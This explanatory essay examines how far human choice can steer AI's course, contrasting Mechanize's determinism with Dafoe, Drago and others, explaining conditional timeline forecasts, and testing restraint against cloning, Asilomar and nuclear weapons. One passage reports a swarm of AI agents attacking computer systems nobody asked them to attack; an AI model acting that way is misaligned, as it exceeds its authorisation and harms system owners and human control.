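# How far human choice can shape the long-term course of AI, and what timeline forecasts assume about it

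## What it means to steer AI, and what a timeline forecast is

The people who build artificial intelligence (AI), study it and write laws about it disagree over how much anyone can influence its trajectory. AI's trajectory is its long-run course, including which systems people build, the order and speed in which they build them, who controls them, and which effects last. Steering AI means deliberately making its trajectory differ from what it would otherwise have been. Technological determinists see little room for steering because they think technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it.

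Opinions differ on how far people can steer AI. In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all jobs, argued in *The future of AI is already written* that people will end up with much the same inventions in much the same order, whatever anyone decides today (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). In November 2026 Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) published a report on its autumn conference, *AI's Future Is Still a Choice*, whose title suggests the opposite view.

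The two positions overlap more than their contradictory headlines suggest, because the two groups have different questions in mind when they talk about "the future of AI".

### Four questions in one

- **Whether:** will anyone ever build a given kind of AI?
- **When:** in what year does it arrive, and how fast do things move on the way?
- **In what form:** does it help workers or replace them, what safeguards does it have, and which other technologies exist by then?
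- **Who:** who controls it, and who is better off for it?

Barnett and colleagues argue that people cannot choose whether AI will automate work or what form that automation will take. They see AI that merely assists workers as a passing stage and say that agents that take over entire jobs will follow because they are worth more. They accept that barriers and bans can delay a technology, so the only real choice they leave their readers is whether to hasten the change or wait while others bring it about.

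The Stanford organisers were mostly concerned with the form AI takes and who benefits from it. Their conference announcement, *Confronting Our AI Future* (Stanford HAI, 2026), called fears about work and study valid but "not inevitable", and asked for research, policies and design methods that would give people tools to extend what they can do. The organisers took the arrival of more capable AI more or less as given. So did the more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, who signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now" in July 2026. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the signatories think AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that they want governments and industry to steer it towards complementing people. The main disagreement with Mechanize is therefore over the form AI takes, and over whether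 AI that complements workers can last.

Someone can consistently believe that people have no choice about whether AI advances but a great deal of choice about how. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is a clear example. His April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* calls the progress of the underlying technology inexorable, but says people can change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and the way they introduce AI to society. It compares this to steering a bus that can't be stopped.

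Amodei has since gone further on timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he asked the whole industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He calls his proposal pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves, without stopping it. But two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

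Others think he concedes too much. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders treat even whether to build some kinds of AI as an open question. They have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A permanent ban on that kind of AI would still allow many other kinds to be built, so a person can think AI in general is unstoppable and also think this kind is optional.

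### What "we can choose" can mean

People who say "we can choose" may mean different things, even when they are discussing the same question. The weakest claim is that no law of nature forbids another course. A stronger one is that some actor, such as a company, a government or a group of them, could bring that course about. The strongest is that existing actors are likely to do so.

The reaction to Amodei's slowdown proposal shows how much what people could do can differ from what they are likely to do. No physical law requires companies to train the next model on schedule, and some actors could clearly slow the work, since the heads of a few companies direct it and governments can regulate them. As Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the proposal, but President Trump refused, and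 China's state-run *Global Times* attacked it as an attempt to hold China back. Romero guessed that the slowdown would not happen. At the end of September, Trump and six technology executives did sign a voluntary accord on safeguards and outside audits. On the same day, Trump told his audience that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", as IANS reported in *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

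One person may say that we can slow down because AI companies could do it, another may answer that we can't because they never will, and both can be right.

The same ambiguity runs through the Mechanize essay. Barnett and colleagues base their claim on both physical constraints and economic incentives. Physical constraints limit what is possible, but incentives only make a course attractive, and an actor can still decline it. Much of what sounds like a claim about possibility is therefore a prediction about behaviour. They would answer that if one actor declines, another takes over, so it matters whether "we" means one company or everyone able to build the technology. Amodei's "infeasible" needs similar care. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, so he presumably thinks one company can stop but doubts that everyone can be persuaded or forced to.

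Even when nothing physical prevents people from choosing the world's long-run course, other barriers often do. *On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes three: people poorly understand how their actions affect that course, many of them care more about the short term, and they find it hard to act together. Meanwhile, forces that nobody chose shape much of what happens. The essay's example is factory farming, which grew out of many separate preferences for meat working through a market, even though many people find it repugnant.

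That essay also uses a stricter definition of steering than the one above. It requires steerers to be farsighted enough to anticipate how future forces will act on one another, and humanity has done little steering of that kind. The looser definition requires only a deliberate act that changes the result, though the change is harder to establish than the intent. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was certainly deliberate, but it counts as steering only if it changes something about AI's later course.

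### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Most arguments about when and whether concern a few imagined levels of AI, and the names for them are slippery.

One common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all mental work. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, describes AGI as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. This second definition requires less breadth ("most" rather than "nearly all") but more skill, because matching people is not enough. A forecaster who switches definitions may shift a date by years without changing any belief about the technology.

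Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The term gained a second meaning on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence". A federal press release about "super intelligence" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot. Hindustan Times explains in *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* that the order binds only the executive branch and that existing statutes keep the old term. The bill from Casar and Sanders is about superintelligence in the older sense.

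Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. This term, too, has a loose sense and a strict one. When Amodei wrote in September that it was starting to happen across the industry, he meant that AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI. The Indian Express uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, often called "full" recursive self-improvement. By the end of 2026, the loose kind was under way, but nobody had demonstrated the full kind.

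### How to read a timeline forecast

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach some defined level of ability. Careful forecasters seldom name a single date. They spread probability over the years, and the simplest way to show the result is as a running total. Here is a made-up forecast for AGI, as someone might give it in December 2026:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
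|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% |
| 2029 | 25% |
| 2032 | 50% |
| 2040 | 70% |
| 2060 | 85% |

The median forecast is the year by which the total probability reaches 50%, here 2032. The forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year, so a headline like "expert expects AGI in 2032" would be a poor summary of her view. She gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 15% chance of arriving after 2060 or never. Her most likely years are 2028 and 2029. The total rises 20 points over those two years, or ten a year, and then 25 points over the next three, or about eight a year. The median is later than her most likely years because of the long tail of late dates.

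A conditional forecast holds only if a stated assumption does. Suppose the table assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose also that the forecaster sees a 30% chance of an international agreement to slow it, and that under such an agreement she would put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at only 10%. Her overall chance for that date is then

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%,

and her overall median falls somewhere between 2033 and 2040. Her beliefs about the technology are the same in both forecasts. The later date comes entirely from what she thinks people will do. A reader who took the table for her overall view would suppose that she had weighed human choice and found it made no difference, when she had simply left it out.

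Forecasters do not always state the condition, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz did in November 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away. He then listed four ways that could fail to happen. Two are human decisions: others could stop the AI companies, or the companies could choose to stop. The estimates could also be wrong, or progress could hit a bottleneck.

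### Where AI stands in December 2026

The extrapolation starts from rapid recent progress. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, rates them by how long a human programmer would need for the software tasks they can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts this time at about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate is very rough, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks. AI also writes most of the code at the major AI companies, whereas four years earlier models could barely produce a coherent line, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In the autumn METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that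 the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own help with the research. Human researchers still direct that work. Outsiders cannot fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Everyday use lags well behind. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, a senior fellow at Stanford HAI, said he had never seen such a gap between what a technology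 can do and "what's actually on the ground". Much about how people will use AI is therefore still unsettled, but the companies building it may have less time to make decisions about the next systems than they had a year ago.

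## The argument that the course of AI is already fixed

Historians and sociologists were arguing about who controls technology long before the founders of Mechanize were. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the two usual versions of technological determinism. In the strong version, society can only adapt to technology. In the weak version, society also influences technology, but technology has the greater influence. A strong determinist would expect a law against some kind of AI to fail, while a weak determinist would expect it to have some effect, though less than its drafters hoped.

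Between the 1960s and the 1980s, scholars including Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul wrote about technology almost as if it had a will. The next generation, the social constructivists, studied individual inventions closely and emphasized the role of people in shaping them. The people who developed the bicycle, for example, had rival ideas, went down many dead ends and could not have known what it would eventually look like. "Technological determinist" became a term for criticizing opponents. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who later led work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, began his doctorate in a department that held the constructivist view, where he was taught that no serious scholar was a determinist. In his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*, he tried to save what is right in the idea. He restated the paper's main points in a February 2025 interview with 80,000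 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

### When competition overrides choice

Dafoe treats determinism as a family of claims, some of which leave a lot of room for choice. One is that people can build their political aims into objects, as the planners of Paris did when they cut straight boulevards that cavalry could use against rioters. Such technology constrains later generations, but only because somebody chose the design. Another is that large systems gather momentum. Americans had a real choice about whether to build their cities around the car, but once they had done so, it became expensive to make those cities walkable. Winner argued that inventions have so many unintended consequences that perhaps neither human plans nor any deeper structure controls the course of technology.

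The claim most similar to Mechanize's is about very long-run patterns. Over thousands of years, societies have used more energy, put up taller buildings and travelled faster, even when many of the people involved were worse off. Farming, for example, probably made the typical person less healthy for a long time.

Dafoe thinks constructivists and determinists can both be right, depending on the scale they study. Researchers who follow individual decisions nearly always conclude that people and ideas matter, while those who compare whole civilisations tend to see patterns that no one chose. He compares the determinist to someone who notices that the sea rises and falls with the Moon, while colleagues who study ripples insist that wind and thrown stones move the water. A large-scale pattern can be real before anyone knows what causes it, but it still has to have a cause.

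Dafoe's candidate is military and economic competition. When a new technology appears, each group can at first choose whether to use it. Once one group gains an advantage from it, the others must copy that group or lose resources to it. This can happen without a war, because governments and companies can foresee the result and adapt beforehand. An old reply to determinism is that technology merely opens a door, but Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

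His main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships, showed what their cannon could do to the shore, and promised to come back with more. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. The Japanese had made a real choice, but it held only as long as stronger countries left them alone.

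The example supports a fairly modest determinism. Competition removes options that put a society at too great a disadvantage to its rivals, and leaves the rest. Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its preference for local government, until around the Second World War, when they became too expensive. A society can also go a very long time without facing competition, especially on an island. And competition removes these options only if rivals cannot or will not agree to hold back together.

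### The Mechanize argument in six steps

Barnett and colleagues also rely on competition, but they draw a much stronger conclusion. Their argument has six steps:

1. Inventions appear soon after they become possible, and often several people make them independently.
2. Societies that have never met arrive at the same basic technologies, so there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
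3. People can hold back a technology that has good substitutes. They cannot hold back one that quickly gives large economic or military advantages that nothing else provides.
4. AI that does whole jobs will outcompete AI that helps people do them, and countries that refuse it will fall far behind.
5. So full automation of work will come.
6. So people can only hasten it or wait.

The authors compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They qualify this with phrases such as "to a first approximation" and "roughly", so one or two counterexamples can't refute the argument. But the qualifications also limit the argument, because a claim about the rough course of civilisation may imply little about the next twenty years, or about differences that matter a great deal to the people living through them.

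### Several people often invent the same thing

The examples of simultaneous invention are good. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, without knowing of each other, worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an invention still in progress, for an almost identical design. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, a month before Frank Whittle ran his in Britain.

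Scholars have collected such cases for a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton counted 261 in 1961, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. Merton also noticed that people had been independently discovering this pattern since at least the early 1800s. He concluded that such "multiples" are the rule, and that discoveries made only once are exceptions that need explaining. As the historian of science John Hedley Brooke puts it, Merton saw these single discoveries as "forestalled multiples", meaning that someone else would have made the discovery but stopped on hearing the news. Scientists' anxiety about coming first is evidence for this, since they would have little reason to hurry if nobody else were close.

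A list of striking cases can't show how common they are, though, because nobody lists the inventions that only one person made. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that try to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. But only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project, which suggests about 2.5% per project if people were on average halfway through. A study of structural biology, where nearly every team deposits its finished protein models in one database, found that 2.9% of proteins had been worked on independently by more than one team. Patents give a far lower figure. From 1998 to 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes between rival claimants to the same invention, equal to about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

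Clancy then asks how long the world would have to wait for an idea if its first discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 0.97 to the 20th power, or 54%. At 2% a year, it is 67%. So for an ordinary idea, it is more likely than not that nobody else would publish it within two decades.

These figures probably understate Merton's case. They leave out people who would have made a discovery but stopped when they heard someone else had made it, and they count minor and major results equally. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. AI that can do any job is one of the biggest such ideas, and several rich companies are pursuing it. Barnett and colleagues' argument is therefore fairly strong here, because if one AI company closed tomorrow, others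 would probably reach most of the same results.

Even if individual inventors are replaceable, it doesn't follow that the course of a technology is fixed. Hall and Héroult lived in industrial countries with the same chemistry, improving electric generators and a ready market for a cheap light metal. Von Ohain and Whittle worked in countries that were rearming. Such cases show that removing one person changes little when conditions stay the same, but not what happens when a law, an agreement between governments or a large shift in funding changes conditions for everybody.

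Wars have provided a rough test of the claim that everyone develops the same things in the same order. Clancy describes research on the First World War, which cut scientists on the two sides off from each other. Their citations of enemy work fell by 85%, and the subjects of their papers drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. When contact resumed, Soviet work helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Both groups could have made the other's discoveries, but for decades they often did not, which is evidence against the claim. However, renewed contact did not obviously transform mathematics as a whole, so the two groups' work may have differed more in detail than in general direction.

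For AI itself, Barnett and colleagues offer one piece of evidence about timing. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Dafoe made a similar argument to 80,000 Hours. He said the basic methods for training neural networks existed well before they were useful, because computing cost too much. In his view, once computing is cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, somebody is likely to make the breakthrough, so it can't come much earlier or much later.

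Luke Drago reads the same history differently in *Technocalvinism*. Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return, and it released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted the product would succeed. Drago thinks choices like these brought general intelligence decades closer. That estimate seems too high, since others would have been tempted to try the same things as computing got cheaper. But even a shift of only five years would mean that the date was not fixed.

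### What the Aztecs had in common with the Spanish

Barnett and colleagues argue that most problems have one good solution, and they cite two cases in which similar solutions arose separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had developed apart from his own for more than 10,000 years but had much in common with it. The Aztecs had irrigated and terraced fields, cities on a grid, the number zero, dyed cotton, money, a monarch, hereditary nobles, tax officials and a standing army. Evolution likewise produced very similar camera-like eyes in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives.

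The list leaves out the differences, some of them large. The Spanish crossed the ocean, and they had steel weapons and guns. The essay includes the wheel among the things that civilisations developed independently of each other, but Drago points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and never on carts. The Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long at Coba but had no wheeled vehicles. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push barrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

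He gives other examples. Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. People in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never created states with bureaucracies, because they dealt with their problems in other ways.

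A determinist can reply that these are only delays. Carts did reach Mexico, states did spread, and chemists have now worked out the concrete. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, since a determinist can always say that a missing technology needs more time. That goes a bit too far, because the theory would be weakened if a valuable and feasible technology went unadopted for many centuries despite plenty of contact between societies. But he is right that the argument depends heavily on the word "eventually". Cities and writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years before they appeared in Mexico, and this counts as convergence because both regions ended up with them. Yet a politician who delayed a dangerous technology by even twenty years would have done something remarkable.

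The same invention can also have different effects in different societies. Printers in China used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had far less effect there than in Europe, probably in part because Chinese needs thousands of characters where a European language needs a few dozen letters. Computers have since made Chinese type easy to set, which could also count as convergence, but by then European and Chinese history had already diverged for several centuries.

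Sometimes the outcome depends on one person. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. If a few decisions like that have enormous effects, the course of history may be less fixed than lists of shared inventions suggest. This supports contingency in what happens to people more than in which devices they invent. A world that had fought a nuclear war in 1983 might well have rediscovered the same electronics later, but few people would say that its history was roughly the same as ours.

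### Advantages that people won't give up

The Mechanize argument depends on its claim about restraint, because the other evidence shows only that people tend to invent similar things when they try to. Barnett and colleagues say countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity can replace it, but kept nuclear weapons because they have no substitute. They dismiss the worldwide absence of human cloning as a counterexample because clones would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage. They also cite failed attempts to control printing, industrial machinery and encryption.

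Drago objects that the authors have narrowed their claim from saying that technologies emerge almost spontaneously to saying this only of those with decisive advantages. He suspects the argument is circular, because it judges whether a technology's advantage was decisive by whether people built it. The authors can partly answer this, since they set cloning aside for its slow payoff, which can be judged without knowing whether anyone went ahead with it. Still, a fair test would rate a range of technologies by the advantage they offer before looking at which ones people pursued. The essay has a handful of examples, which the authors picked and explained already knowing the results.

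Drago's better objection is that people can create substitutes. The authors treat the existence of a good substitute as a fact about the world that decides whether restraint is possible. But solar and wind power once cost far more than fossil fuels. Governments subsidised them anyway to provide an alternative to a harmful technology, manufacturers learned by making more, and prices fell until solar and wind could compete. This is an example of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order.

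Dafoe thinks steering technology onto a different path is worth trying but harder than it sounds. Someone has to identify two technically workable paths, pick one that others are not already following, and predict the consequences of each. He told 80,000 Hours that the market pays well for the ability to identify workable paths, so neglected ones should be hard to find. He also suspects that most stories about missed alternatives, such as electric cars a century ago, underrate how much better the winning technology was at the time.

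The claim about restraint also assumes that humanity will stay as bad at acting together as it has been. Unlike the stream in the metaphor, people can plan and build institutions for making joint decisions, and their ability to do so has changed over history. If rival governments could make agreements about AI and check that others were keeping them, Dafoe's competitive mechanism would be much weaker, because no one could gain by going first. The failure of sixteenth-century kings to control printing is weak evidence about what such governments could do.

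AI may itself help people coordinate. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours about the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that reads people's views on a political question and drafts a statement they can all support. It did this better than the human mediators in the study. Getting two suspicious governments to limit their best military technology would be much harder. A determinist could also reply that a civilisation might learn to coordinate over a century or two, but the companies building AI expect to make the important decisions within years. For the Mechanize view to be wrong, coordination would have to improve quickly, or existing institutions would have to be good enough for the particular agreement needed.

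### Replacing workers or helping them

Barnett and colleagues expect AI that replaces workers to win out over AI that assists them, because it will have an advantage in almost every job. They illustrate this advantage with cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner makes a person faster, but somebody still has to be there. A robot that cleans alone needs nobody, so a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once.

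Drago argues that assistive tools could stay competitive for a long time because they would have many more individual customers than automation has corporate ones, and developers who serve many customers learn faster and cut costs. He thinks this opportunity is limited in time, because once many people have lost their incomes, they can no longer pay for tools that would keep them employable. Part of his case relied on the weakness of AI agents in 2025, when they often failed at simple tasks. That part is now less convincing, since by 2026 agents could finish software work that takes a person many hours. His argument about who pays for which kind of AI does not depend on agents being weak, but it was always more speculative.

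The cleaning example also assumes that cost per room alone determines whether people or robots do the work. Governments set liability laws, taxes on labour and machines, and rules about which decisions a human must make, all of which affect what is cheapest to use. Proponents would say that a country with restrictive rules falls behind countries without them. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how governments will behave toward one another, and it doesn't follow from the fact that robots can clean rooms without people.

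### A determinist who disagrees

In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts much of the theory behind the Mechanize essay but rejects its conclusion. Keller thinks that how a society produces things explains much about what kind of society it is. Rice farmers need shared irrigation, so they have to cooperate more than wheat farmers. Heavy ploughs reward male strength more than hoes do, and societies that farm with them tend to be more patriarchal. Keller therefore worries that under full automation, a government that no longer needs its citizens' work will have less reason to treat them well.

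Keller then responds to the metaphor of the stream by noting that a great deal of the world's water stays in lakes, clouds and glaciers, some of it for a million years. Societies, too, can stay off the path of least resistance. For example, the Amish still live largely without modern technology, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. These examples show that local exceptions can last, but not that a large country could hold back from AI while its rivals used it. A determinist whose argument relies on competition can point out that the Amish live under the protection of a state with the world's strongest army.

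Keller's better example is the end of the British Empire. Britain was too small to govern so much of the world forever, so America, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while millions of people were displaced and hundreds of thousands died when India did. Borders and political institutions from that period still shape these countries. A historian who had correctly predicted independence for all four would have missed most of what their inhabitants cared about.

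### From "inevitable" to "hasten it"

Even if a development in AI is bound to happen eventually, it doesn't follow that nothing we do matters. Our choices could still affect when it happens, what form it takes and who controls it. Everyone dies eventually, but medicine still matters because people care about when and how they die.

Ancient philosophers called a version of this mistake the idle argument: if you are fated to recover from your illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic Chrysippus answered that calling the doctor may be part of how you are fated to recover. Likewise, if full automation is certain and will leave most people better off, that might be only because people spent the preceding years arranging for it. Their work would not be pointless even if the outcome were completely determined.

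Barnett and colleagues also need some choices to matter, since they want readers to hasten automation. If people can bring it forward, its date isn't fixed, and the date matters if, as they argue, earlier automation would bring cures sooner. This gives them an answer to one of Drago's jibes, that people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to work for it. Drago compares them to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and wrote pamphlets to bring it about. But a person can consistently think an end is certain and work to reach it sooner, as long as they don't also claim that it makes no difference whether others work to delay it.

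The argument that someone else will do it anyway also applies to both the benefits and the harms of acting. Suppose that a start-up would bring full automation forward by a year if it had no rivals. If rivals would do the same work only a month later, the founders' choice to go in or stay out changes the date by only a month. The more replaceable the founders are, the less difference their choice makes. An engineer deciding whether to join them therefore cannot count the lives saved by faster automation and then dismiss its risks on the ground that somebody else would have caused them.

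Mechanize has a commercial reason to favor its essay's conclusion, since its business is automating work. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago notes that skilled researchers are scarce enough for Meta to have reportedly offered one of them more than a billion dollars, so a company in this field badly needs to persuade people to join. Drago also has an interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is building AI that acts for individual users. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but Mechanize's may help explain why its essay has so much more on why automation is coming than on why people should want it sooner.

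Scholars of science and technology have also long worried that belief in inevitability is antidemocratic, as Dotson (2015) notes. If nobody can change the course of a technology, there is no decision for people to vote on and nobody to blame for the outcome. Drago compares "the incentives made me do it" to the excuse of following orders. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that people who want to change history need to know where competitive pressure is strong, or they will spend their effort where it has no lasting effect. This is a reason not to respond to claims of inevitability by insisting that everything is open.

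So the case for hastening has to rest on its benefits and harms. The essay offers material abundance, longer lives and relief from suffering. It says almost nothing about the transition, although earlier in 2025, in an article that Drago quotes, Barnett had put the chance of human wages crashing below subsistence within 20 years at roughly one in three. Mechanize has argued elsewhere that taxes, investments and charity would support people, as governments already redistribute a great deal of income. That could work, but somebody has to set it up while workers still have some bargaining power. Keller also sees harm in delay, and expects that people will die because opponents hold up self-driving cars and other lifesaving technology. But if wages are going to collapse, a country would be much better off with ten years to arrange another income for its people than with two.

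## Technologies that societies stopped, delayed or redirected

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can't hold back a technology with quick, large and irreplaceable advantages. This rule can be tested against history, and their opponents have listed technologies that people did hold back.

Those lists mix cases in which a society never used a technology, got it years late, or had it but changed what people did with it. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), by the philosopher Nir Eisikovits, gives the example of American school districts that ban phones. These bans have changed how teenagers use phones without affecting whether anyone makes them.

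### Human cloning

On 23 February 1997, news leaked that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. Governments rushed to ban human cloning, while several groups promised to go ahead with it. One of them, the Raëlian religious movement, said it had produced 14 cloned children by 2004 but never let anyone test them. In September 2026 there was still no scientific evidence of a cloned human, according to Lin's *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*.

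Law only partly explains why human reproductive cloning has not gone ahead. The World Economic Forum (2017) counted more than 40 countries with formal bans, but the United States and China had no national law against it. Cloning is also difficult. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor, recounts in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) that researchers first cloned human embryos in 2013, and only to make stem cells. In 2018 a Chinese team reported the first cloned monkeys, but about 80 embryos led to only six pregnancies and two live births, a failure rate that would deter most doctors from trying the procedure on women.

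Societies have lost little so far by doing without cloning. Medical researchers had wanted cloned embryos as a source of stem cells that a patient's immune system would accept, but since 2007 they have been able to make similar cells from ordinary skin cells.

Barnett and colleagues set cloning aside because it pays off slowly and became feasible only about a generation ago. They are right on both points, and the technique is even a little newer than they suggest, since it has worked on human embryos only since 2013. A government that cloned its best physicists would have to wait 25 years or more, and the clones would share the physicists' genes but might have no interest in physics. The absence of clones is therefore weak evidence about whether countries could resist AI that pays off within months.

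But their reply is about competing nations, which were never the most likely customers for human cloning. Greely points out that there are still grieving parents, scientists hungry for fame and billionaires who might like a copy of themselves, and none of them would have to wait decades to benefit. Companies sell cloned pets and livestock, and a champion polo team has used cloned ponies. Yet he knew of nobody who had recently even announced an attempt to clone a human, and he called this a real mystery. Disgust, danger and professional norms seem to have held people back even in countries without a ban. Their reply doesn't fully account for this restraint, though probably few people badly want a clone.

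If one generation is too short to count against the claim that a technology is inevitable, it can't support that claim either. Some believers in inevitability did give dates. MIT Technology Review's *Dolly at 10* (2007) recommended a book arguing that human cloning was inevitable, and suggested that news of a real cloned baby might come within another ten years.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

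In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off some experiments, such as inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria, until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines, which prohibited a few kinds of experiment. The agency relaxed the guidelines within a few years as the early fears came to look exaggerated.

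The full pause lasted about seven months and delayed a small number of laboratories. Researchers could also use weakened bacteria, which were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, instead of the most worrying methods. By 1978 they had made human insulin in bacteria.

*AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) cites Asilomar to support flexible rules that industry helps to develop, but there was hardly an industry at the time. Public grants paid for most of the research, so the agency that wrote the rules could also withdraw a laboratory's funding. The scientists were few, many knew each other, and none had investors expecting a return.

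### Nuclear weapons and blinding lasers

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test of restraint. On 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy told a news conference that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. There were nine in 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

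Kennedy's forecast was conditional, though people often cite it as a failed prediction. He gave those numbers for a world in which negotiators were not "successful", and he was defending talks on a test ban at the time. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Diplomacy may have prevented what he feared, fewer governments may have wanted the bomb than he thought, or he may have stressed the danger to win support for a treaty. We can't determine how much each of these mattered from the difference between the 25 nuclear states he warned of and the actual nine.

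The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reports in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa went further than the others, building six bombs and then dismantling them around 1990. Inspectors could monitor reactors and enrichment plants, and the superpowers pressed their allies not to build bombs. The American arsenal also protected West Germany, Japan and South Korea. No other weapon matches a nuclear bomb, but an ally's protection can sometimes give a government the security it wants from one.

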